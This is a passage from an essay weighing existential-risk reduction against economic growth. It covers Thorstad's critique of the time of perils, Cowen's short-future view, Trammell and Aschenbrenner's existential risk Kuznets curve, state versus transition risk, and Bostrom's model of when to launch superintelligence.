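*Background risk*, the danger from everything a project doesn't address, causes a similar problem. In 2017, the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. On their most favourable estimate of the risk, the spending saves a year of life for about 12 cents.

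When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost of saving a year of life rises to $50. When he also assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises to $250. The cost rises because Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a future of 10,000 centuries, while a civilization with a 20% risk per century can expect about five more if it survives this one, so each dollar does a two-thousandth as much good. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

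Thorstad also applies the point to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars of safety work beats a million dollars of global health work if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stop at each new planet for perhaps a thousand years, until it was crowded enough for people to leave. With that change, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century. So even rapid expansion does little to support the pessimist's case for safety work unless the risk falls a long way.

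### Reasons to expect lasting safety

If the risk fell from 20% to 0.01%, humanity would be 2,000 times safer, and Thorstad doubts the reasons people have given for expecting this. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes that it will mature, as a person does, and acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad questions how much these virtues could achieve. Unity would give a government that already answers to a twentieth of humanity at most twenty times as many people to protect. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters probably won't accept a government much more patient than they are.

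The factor of twenty is a weaker objection than it looks, because it measures how much more a united world would care about a catastrophe, and the risk may not fall in the same proportion. Twenty times as much concern might nearly eliminate some dangers and barely affect others. Thorstad concedes that several virtues together might be enough, but says nobody has given a detailed argument for this.

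He is also sceptical that space settlement would help soon enough. Settling other planets protects people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. An engineered virus or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth might well reach Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but humanity won't have such settlements for millennia. One reader of the paper's forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), replied that it would be much harder for a plague to reach Mars unnoticed and then to spread among people living behind airlocks. That seems true of an ordinary plague, but less so of a virus designed to lie dormant.

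Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for a time of perils is the economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he has doubts about it too. He leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by giving one authority the power to manage every other risk, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many pessimists see AI as both the greatest danger and the best hope of lasting safety.

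Carl Shulman gave a longer list of reasons in the comments on the forum version. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilization could make biological attacks harmless. Small local factories could rebuild industry after a disaster. AI systems that do what people intend could block those that don't, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a stable state like this. Several of these technologies would create new dangers. For example, an AI police force that nobody can remove might keep a tyranny in power. But the list includes several routes to safety, and humanity needs only one to work.

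Readers also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, which it could not have done with a 20% risk in every century. So if the risk is high now, it must have risen recently. One commenter argued that a return to low risk is no stranger than a risk that rises once and then stays high for ever. Another answered that if such large changes are rare, we should expect present conditions to continue. Thorstad told the readers who appealed to prior probabilities that they needed an argument for a time of perils to justify a high enough credence in it. Neither side can settle this without looking at the particular technologies.

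### How much confidence the argument needs

The philosopher Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the case for safety doesn't require the time of perils to be likely. An early version of Thorstad's paper called the time of perils "probably false", and the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell thinks neither judgment is enough to defeat the case for safety, because a 1% chance of enormous stakes can still account for most of the expected value.

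Thorstad's numbers support this. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance to two such dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the likely case and 160 in the unlikely one. The expected gain is about 1.7 centuries, 94% of which comes from the unlikely case. The unlikely case would contribute less than the likely one only if its probability were below about one in 1,600.

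A gain of 1.7 centuries is seventeen times what the simple model gives, but it would be astronomical only if the safe period were longer or richer. If that period lasted a billion years at today's level of value, a 1% chance of it would make the same project worth about 1,600 centuries.

Chappell allows that someone may sincerely give the time of perils a negligible probability, as most people do with the promises of a Pascal's mugger. But Shulman's routes to safety are so varied that being more than 99.9% sure they will all fail seems hard to justify. Thorstad is right that people shouldn't pick 1% merely because it sounds modest, since the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to be high now, fall sharply soon and stay low for a very long time.

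A commenter under *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that people who believe in lasting safety are overconfident too. To give a real chance to a future of millions of years, they must think humanity would have only a minuscule chance of dying out in the fiftieth century if it got that far. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall gradually. If it falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of the century, the expected length of the future has no upper limit.

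The expected length of humanity's future depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk is 1/2 this century, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on in later centuries, humanity can expect only about 16 more centuries, even with a billion years available. If the risk is instead 1/2, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, humanity can expect about 3,600 centuries within the same limit. That is more than 200 times as long, though no estimate in either sequence seems overconfident.

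Another reader of Thorstad's forum post pointed out that survival is evidence of safety. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1% per century, the average is 10.5%. Surviving ten centuries would make the lower figure much more likely and reduce the average to about 3%, even though the true risk hadn't changed.

Uncertainty about the risk makes a long future more likely, but it strengthens the case for safety work less than it seems to. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% per century for ever and an even chance that it is 0.01% per century for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because a higher risk gives the project more to remove but shortens the future in proportion. Multiplying a tenth of the average risk by the average length of the future, about 5,000 centuries, wrongly gives a value of 50 centuries. The argument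 for safety needs some chance that the same world is dangerous now and safe later, which Shulman's reasons support and general uncertainty about the risk does not.

### Cowen's short future

Cowen doubts that humanity will ever be safe for long. When Wiblin asked how many people might live in the future, Cowen said he thought the most likely number was about ten billion at a time for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He doesn't expect people to leave the galaxy, or perhaps even the solar system. His main reason is that wars keep recurring. He agrees that a very violent war may be getting less likely each year, but thinks one will happen given enough time. He also expects weapons to become cheaper and easier to carry. He sees some further evidence in the absence of alien probes, which suggests that civilizations elsewhere haven't spread through space.

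He told Wiblin he thought the chance of extinction within a hundred years was extremely small, and he roughly estimated the chance of a collapse into something like roving, violent bands within a thousand years at 10% or more. If we treat that collapse as the end of civilization, 10% in a thousand years is about 1% a century, which means civilization lasts about 9,500 years on average. His half-serious guess of 700 or 800 years implies a risk of about 12% a century. He also expects the risk to rise over the next hundred years, so a constant rate only roughly represents his view.

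Wiblin said the view seemed stable only if the risk is high enough that humanity will almost certainly never reach the stars, but not so high that preventing extinction becomes overwhelmingly important. Otherwise, Cowen would have to hold that growth is the best way to prevent a catastrophe. Cowen answered that even if everything ends in ten thousand years, faster growth now would benefit billions of people over that time, and that benefit would dominate the moral calculation. He would bet against humanity still being here in three million years, with each of us owning a galaxy.

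The range that Wiblin described exists in Thorstad's simple model. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether civilization can expect to last 750 years or 9,500, so a short future doesn't make safety overwhelmingly important. At a risk of 1% a century, removing all of this century's risk would be worth about as much as making everybody 1% better off for as long as civilization lasts. If a growth policy could achieve a lasting gain much larger than that, Cowen would be right to prefer it.

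Cowen's position is less secure once he allows that he could be wrong about the future. Wiblin said that even a 10% chance of a vast future should matter a great deal. Cowen agreed, but wondered whether the chance might be more like 1%, which reminded him of Pascal's wager. A 1% chance is much too large for that comparison. A 1% chance of a billion years adds ten million expected years, a thousand times as many as the ten thousand in his example. To dismiss that chance, he would need to be more than 99.999% sure that humanity won't last that long, or think that nothing we do now can change the odds that it will.

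Cowen also conceded that if civilization is likely to end quite soon, there is no long horizon to justify maximising growth either, and people would have to choose by moral rules instead. Advocates of growth seldom mention this concession.

### What high risk does to growth

The benefits of growth arrive over time, so a catastrophe destroys them too. Suppose growth work makes every century, including this one, 1% better. In the simple model, this adds 1% to the value of the future. At a risk of 20%, the future is worth 4*v*, so the improvement is worth 0.04*v*, or about four years of life like ours. At a risk of 0.1%, the same improvement would be worth about ten centuries of life like ours.

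The table compares it with cutting this century's risk by one percentage point, again in centuries like ours.

| | 20% risk in every century | 1% risk in every century | 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole future | 4 | 99 | 6,400 |
| Making every century 1% better | 0.04 | 0.99 | 64 |
| Cutting this century's risk by one point | 0.05 | 1 | 80 |

The amounts differ enormously between columns, but within each column the two projects are worth nearly the same. Each project makes the whole future about 1% more valuable, so anything that lowers the value of the future lowers the value of both. Someone who switches from safety to lasting improvements in welfare because the risk is high loses just as much there. Thorstad concludes instead that high risk favours helping people alive now, because it lowers the value of both saving for the future and preventing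 extinction.

Lasting high risk reduces the value of safety work more than the value of growth work that only brings benefits forward. Suppose growth work brings a much better standard of living, now five centuries away, one year closer. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 33% chance of getting there, so the risk takes away two-thirds of the benefit. The same risk takes away nearly all the value of preventing extinction. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 8,000 years of life like ours if the danger lasts two centuries, but only five years if it never ends. Lasting danger therefore removes safety's huge lead over this kind of growth work, as any short future does, but it doesn't show that growth is the better choice.

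The better choice then depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk. A civilization with a constant 20% risk per century can expect about 500 more years if it survives this one. On the rough costs quoted earlier, biosecurity and growth would do equal good per dollar if it could expect 5,000 years, so with only 500, growth does up to ten times as much good. But if $20 billion of AI safety work could cut the risk by three percentage points, as in the example based on Shah's guess, a million dollars of it would add more than six hours to humanity's expected future. The same money spent on growth would bring progress forward by about a third of a second.

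## Whether growth itself brings safety

The case for growth would be much stronger if growth also made humanity more likely to survive. The sixth premise of the argument for safety is that one more growth worker lowers existential risk by less than one more safety worker. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have done the most to challenge that premise. They argue that stopping growth isn't safe, because the world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses, and each year with them carries some risk.

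Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of his and Trammell's paper alone, under Trammell's supervision, and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). He warned that even a short period of stagnation could substantially reduce humanity's prospects. By 2024 the two had replaced his model with a simpler one that doesn't need a growing population. In their December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

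### Less time in danger

Bostrom seems to have been the first to distinguish two kinds of risk from technology, according to the forum entry *State vs. step risk*. *State risk* is the risk from each year spent at a given level of technology, such as the yearly chance of war between countries with nuclear weapons. *Transition risk*, or step risk, is the risk from moving to a new level, such as the danger of first running an experiment that nobody fully understands.

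Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year while humanity passes through a dangerous range of technology, and zero afterwards. If the passage takes 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the passage takes 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. Each level of technology is as dangerous as before, but people spend half as long there. In general, if δ(*A*) is the yearly hazard at technology level *A* and *s*(*A*) is the speed at which technology passes that level, cumulative risk is

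∫ δ(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*.

Faster growth can therefore look dangerous to people living through it and still be safer overall. If technology jumps ten years ahead while the hazard is rising, the next year is riskier than it would have been, but humanity would have reached that level of technology anyway and has skipped ten years of risk. A boom followed by a slump doesn't have this benefit, because it raises the danger for a while and then returns society to the old path.

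If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology grows, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. A permanent acceleration can sometimes prevent it. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% per century and halves whenever technology doubles. If the technology level is 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in successive centuries, cumulative risk grows without limit. If a permanent acceleration makes the level 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on instead, cumulative risk adds up to about 0.16, and humanity has about an 85% chance of surviving indefinitely.

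Permanent stagnation, by contrast, makes catastrophe certain eventually. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Stopping one technology may not keep the world as it is. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power, which led to more coal burning because demand for energy kept growing.

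These results are about the chance of surviving indefinitely, but even a certain catastrophe could come earlier or later. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked in a comment on Leopold Aschenbrenner's post whether the expected number of lives mattered more. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now and further progress would soon raise it to 1% permanently. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years if progress stops and about 100 if it continues. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds with a very long future are so much more valuable that they should dominate the decision, though he wanted to think more about the other worlds. His answer won't satisfy someone who is nearly certain that humanity will never be safe. If that person also expects new weapons to keep raising the risk, as Cowen does, faster growth may make the future shorter as well as richer.

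### Why richer societies buy more safety

Faster progress through dangerous levels helps only if safer levels lie ahead, and the model so far gives no reason to expect them. In the next step, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a government give up some consumption to lower the hazard. It might ban a risky industrial process or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. If *A* is the most that society could consume with its technology and *x* is the share it does consume, the hazard is proportional to

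*A*^α *x*^β.

The exponent α measures how much danger technology adds, and β measures how much danger society removes by consuming a smaller share, *x*, of what it could. With the paper's illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves and so does the hazard. If β were not larger than α, growth could not make society safer without lowering consumption.

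Whether people would choose this depends on how much they value extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard formula in which consumption *C* gives welfare of (*C*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), with γ = 1.5. Welfare is then 1 when consumption is 4 and 1.75 when consumption is 64. Halving consumption would reduce welfare by 41% for a society at the lower level, but by only 6% for one at the higher level. The richer society would also lose more in a catastrophe, because its people have better lives.

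Aschenbrenner makes the same point without equations in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress). He notes that we sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago. A poor society puts nearly everything into consumption, so danger grows with the economy. As the society gets richer, it shifts resources to safety and the danger falls. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve, so he and Trammell call this one the *existential risk Kuznets curve*.

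In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year from 1949 and the government discounts the future by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year while consumption still grows by 0.8%. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

Wealth makes society safer in this model, but slowly and at great expense. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the hazard peaks. By my calculation from the model's equations, the hazard takes a century after the peak to return to roughly today's level, and by then society is giving up about 70% of what it could consume.

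The fall in risk also depends on γ being above 1, which means that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. Most estimates from economics are above 1. If γ were below 1, people would always want more consumption enough to keep tolerating some danger, and the hazard would settle at a constant level. A catastrophe would then be certain to happen eventually, even though the government had done exactly what its citizens wanted.

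Physical limits on growth are also a problem for the model. Suppose output can rise only a trillionfold before growth stops. With the simulation's values, the hazard would fall to about 0.0006% a year by then and stay there, so humanity could expect to last roughly another 160,000 years, far short of the billion years in Bostrom's argument. To last a billion years, people would need to care more about later generations than the simulated government does, or find technologies that are safe without sacrifice.

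If governments plan ahead, faster growth can also lower the risk of catastrophe before it makes anyone richer. People who expect their descendants to be richer have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they have more reason to pay for safety now.

### When new technology is the danger

Stopping growth looks much better if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. The economist Charles Jones models this as Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe. If humanity runs ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of ending civilization, it has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or a hundred. In this model, humanity can improve its odds only by leaving some experiments undone.

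Speed affects total transition risk if experiments interact. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, perhaps because regulators can't keep up, humanity faces four times the hazard for half as long, so the total risk doubles. If doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly hazard, going faster reduces the total risk.

Policy can again favour speed, because a more dangerous year gives a government more reason to pay for protection. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens costs the same whether one laboratory might release them or ten. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and running the experiments at the same time doesn't make that equipment cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their equation overstates the savings from shared protection, and they don't offer it as a thorough study of transition risk.

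Commenters on leopold's post discussed how much of today's danger is state risk. One of them, riceissa, started from Ord's estimates, which imply about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century. To estimate the risk if growth stopped now, riceissa would remove AI and unforeseen technologies from the total and reduce the figure for engineered pandemics, which leaves between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from things people haven't invented yet. He supposed that the present hazard was 1% per century and guessed that most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, in which case halting growth would lower the hazard only to about 0.8%.

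Both can be right, because a world that stopped today would have a much safer century than one that carried on, but would still face the later dangers whenever it started again. If it pauses for ten years at a hazard of 0.8% per century and then faces the same 19% risk, the pause has only added a little danger. But if people use those ten years to lower the later risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, the pause makes humanity safer.

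*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the same trade-off for advanced AI, where delay allows more research on controlling it but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory developing AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Unless the extra time is used for safety research, slowing down adds months of exposure to dangerous models without making any step of development safer.

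In Gan's plan, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and only then develops stronger models. Because computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The risk falls to 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on danger and delay. Nobody has measured how productive this research is, and if it is unproductive, the same protection could take years.

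### The growth rate with the least risk

When both kinds of risk are present, going slowly adds state risk and going fast may add transition risk. The table shows a simple example in which state risk is 0.2% a year, the passage takes 100 years at today's speed, and total transition risk rises in proportion to speed. At today's speed, transition risk adds 0.05 to cumulative risk in the mild case and 0.8 in the severe case.

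| Speed of progress | Chance of survival, mild transition risk | Chance of survival, severe transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter of today's | 44% | 37% |
| Half of today's | 65% | 45% |
| Today's | 78% | 37% |
| Twice today's | 82% | 18% |
| Four times today's | 78% | 4% |

The safest speed is twice today's in the mild case and half today's in the severe case. It is above zero in both, which is the main result of the December 2025 version. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

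The newsletter's author concludes that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate may be positive but still lower than the present one. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety. Knowing whether growth is already above the safest rate would require measuring the two kinds of risk, and the existing estimates are mostly guesses.

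Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth brings safety largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

### When protection doesn't keep up

In the basic model, an acceleration speeds up everything that affects risk, including both viruses and vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology accelerates but protection does not. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% per century and rises in proportion to technology, while protective measures cut it by a factor of (1 + *t*)² after *t* centuries. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of lasting survival is 82%. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

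Faster economic growth does not seem to speed up some forms of protection. Governments, for example, may need decades to learn to trust one another's inspectors. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AI safety has a similar disadvantage. As riceissa summarised his view, work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among teams working in parallel than work on safe AI, and it also gains more from extra computing power. Growth supplies more teams and more computers, so it would help the dangerous work more.

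Alex HT, another commenter, answered that Aschenbrenner's model doesn't cover such details. He also accepted that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth might never come. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038. If the whole world grew one percentage point faster until then, it would be about 12% richer. That might raise spending on safety a little, but philanthropic funding for AI safety is set to triple in 2026 alone, for reasons largely unrelated to world income.

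*Differential technology development* avoids the problem by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

In the 2019 draft, economic growth and a shift of workers into safety can have opposite effects on the hazard. The draft has separate sectors for consumption and safety, each with its own workers and scientists. The hazard is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where *C* is the output of consumption goods and *H* the output of safety goods. In Aschenbrenner's simulation for that draft, ε is 0.4, β is 0.3 and about 95% of workers produce consumption goods. If both sectors double in size, the hazard rises by 7%. If another 5% of all workers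 move into safety instead, safety output doubles, consumption falls by about 5% and the hazard falls by about 20%.

In the draft, societies eventually move workers into safety on their own as they get richer, but people who worry about existential risk want this to happen sooner. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* described this as flattening the curve by raising the share of resources that goes to safety while growth continues as before. The commenter thought most people concerned about existential risk were doing this rather than trying to slow growth. Flattening the curve matters most if its peak would otherwise be very high.

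The exponents in these equations are guesses, however, and the conclusions depend on them. If ε is much larger than β in the 2019 draft, catastrophe is inevitable whatever society does, and Aschenbrenner thought the evidence made this surprisingly possible. There also isn't much reason to expect the exponents to stay constant. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful in a century, or the reverse. How risk actually changes will depend on which technologies come first and how dangerous they are, and we can't predict that from an equation with two exponents.

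Thorstad objected to the draft's successor for another reason. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he thought that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 model ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this addresses his criticism. Their claim that richer people have more reason to give up consumption for survival depends less on the equations than any other part of their argument. It doesn't establish that those people's governments will act on that reason.

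### War and rivalry

Carl Shulman's main objection is that the models treat the world as if one sensible planner ran it. In a comment quoted under leopold's post, he wrote that such a planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs, so there would be no nuclear arsenals, and that it would have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop Covid-19. In reality, even the largest country is a small part of the world and gets only a small part of the benefit from making everyone safer. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become.

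*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports part of this with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the firms' resources are above or below a certain level. So extra wealth doesn't reliably make competitors more careful.

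Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. But they argue that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth, and that policy need only become good eventually. Their view has some historical support, since three centuries ago people seem to have spent nothing on preventing man-made extinction. However, the richest countries of the twentieth century built the largest nuclear arsenals, which fits Shulman's objection.

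Governments' short-sightedness may be a bigger failure than their rivalry. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its government would have about 25 times as much reason to prevent extinction if it valued foreigners as much as Americans. If it instead valued all later generations of Americans, it could have thousands of times as much reason. But patience doesn't end rivalry, because governments that care about the distant future also have more reason to fight over who controls it.

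Cowen told Cato Unbound that his remedy is to improve institutions. If Shulman is right, this is the growth work most likely to lower risk. A government that can competently enforce contracts and inspect laboratories helps the economy and makes safety rules effective. Cheaper consumer goods make people richer but don't reduce the rivalry Shulman describes.

### Growth's effect on risk compared with safety work

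Even if growth lowers existential risk, safety work may lower it more per worker. In 2019 Todd asked Aschenbrenner whether society spent so little on safety that investing more in it would do much more good than speeding up growth. Aschenbrenner answered that this "could definitely be the case". In favour of growth, he said that one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer, and so permanently willing to spend more on safety, while the benefit of safety spending may be temporary unless it funds lasting research. His paper didn't compare the two, and Trammell listed the comparison among the extensions he hoped others would work on.

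Using the later simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner roughly estimate that a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. Raising it by a full percentage point would take a leap of about 13 years. If Ord's guess about the effort needed to advance progress is right, that leap would require 13 years of work from everyone alive.

A million dollars of average growth work brings progress forward by about a third of a second, which in this simulation lowers existential risk by about seven in a trillion. The table compares this with the two estimates for safety work quoted earlier.

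| Use of a million dollars | Cut in existential risk |
|---|---|
| General growth, with all of the hazard as state risk | 7 in a trillion |
| Biosecurity, from Greaves and MacAskill's figures | 2 in a trillion |
| AI safety, if $20 billion buys the three points Shah guessed | 1.5 in a million |

If the biosecurity figure is right, growth lowers risk more than biosecurity work does, so the sixth premise is false for biosecurity. Growth would then be the better choice however long the future lasts, not only if it lasts less than 5,000 years. But if the AI safety figure is right, AI safety work lowers risk about 200,000 times as much as growth does.

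The growth figure also rests on two assumptions that favour growth. The first is that progress speeds up protection as much as danger, and the second is that none of the hazard comes from new discoveries. If less than about 30% of the hazard were state risk and the rest came from new discoveries, the growth figure would be worse than even the biosecurity figure.

State risk also increases the harm from overinvesting in safety early. In the earlier example, a decade of excess safety spending left the economy about four months behind, and in a million-year future, a cut in risk of only one in three million would make up for that delay. But if all technology falls four months behind at a hazard of 0.1% a year, the delay itself lowers the chance of survival by about one in 4,600. The extra spending has to lower risk by more than that to make humanity safer. This is a much larger reduction, though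 still only about a fiftieth of a percentage point, and less would be needed if the money sped up vaccines and other protective technology.

A single scientist who moves into safety work delays progress very little. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) distinguishes slowing science from directing energy towards goals other than speeding it up, and this move is an example of the second. If the scientist contributes a hundred times as much to progress as the average person, each year spent on safety instead delays the world's progress by about 0.4 seconds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that delay adds about eight in a trillion to existential risk. The move makes humanity safer if a year of the scientist's safety work reduces existential risk by more than that.

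## Whether the case survives without the far future

Many people don't give later generations the weight that Bostrom's argument requires. In the comments under Max Daniel's post, Jason Crawford wrote that he places some value on future happy lives but dislikes the idea that people today should suffer for people who don't exist yet. He called this a paradox he hadn't resolved. He also said he was not an altruist and described his outlook as enlightened egoism that leaves some room for posterity.

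Others reject the valuation on principle. According to a *person-affecting view*, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Failing to create a person harms no one, so extinction is bad because of what the people who die lose. People with a pure time preference count later generations, but give each one less weight than the one before. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth only 100 years of present welfare. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth one year of present welfare, rather than Bostrom's ten million years.

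### What people alive now gain from each

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If only those years matter, the break-even formula makes one percentage point of extinction risk worth about five months of delay. But the formula counts each year of progress as a whole extra year of good life, and a year of ordinary economic growth, which makes people about 2% richer, is worth much less than that.

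Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Being 2% richer for life is therefore worth about as much as avoiding a one-in-300 chance of death, so avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about three years of 2% growth. Poorer people have more reason to prefer growth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, avoiding the same risk would be worth only about one year of growth to someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American.

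At the rough costs used earlier, a million dollars spent on growth brings progress forward by about a third of a second. Under the American valuation, the same amount spent on biosecurity is worth about a fiftieth of a second of progress, and spent on AI safety it is worth about four hours. Growth therefore does better than biosecurity, but AI safety does tens of thousands of times better than growth. Even if we ignore the far future, the choice between safety and growth still depends mostly on how much risk the safety work removes.

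The calculation also overstates the value of growth by assuming that its benefits arrive at once. In Clancy's model of science, they take 74 years on average to arrive, by which time most people now alive will be dead. A reform that opens a closed market could bring benefits much sooner. On the strictest person-affecting views, growth may do little even for later generations. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the richer people of the future would be different people from those who would otherwise have existed.

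### Waiting while people die

Crawford added that he might discount the future much less if somebody cured ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes up that possibility. Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2003 he argued that safety could justify a delay of millions of years, but here he sets later generations aside, though he says a full judgement would have to include them.

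About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. He supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

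(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These are the points at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom goes on to consider whether waiting would be better.

Bostrom finds that if launching today carries a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. A 3% discount rate lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

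The waits are so short partly because people in the model die too quickly. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure for daily deaths implies 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The rate is lower because most people are still far from old age. If the model starts at that rate and raises it slowly as today's population ages, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade.

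Even so, someone who cares only about present people should accept far less delay than a longtermist would. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point justifies waiting about five months at Bostrom's death rate, or about a year and a half at the actual one. But safety work that causes no delay is extremely valuable on his assumptions, because cutting the risk by a percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, compared with five months if people go on living normal lifespans. His argument supports both avoiding long pauses and doing more safety research before the launch.

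People who are old or ill have the most to gain from an early launch. But in *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy. A badly designed pause, for example, could drive research underground or into the military. The models also have little bearing on ordinary growth work, since a reform that opens a closed market won't extend anyone's life by a thousand years.

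### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reply most directly to people who don't care about the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the method American agencies use to decide whether a road or pollution rule is worth its cost.

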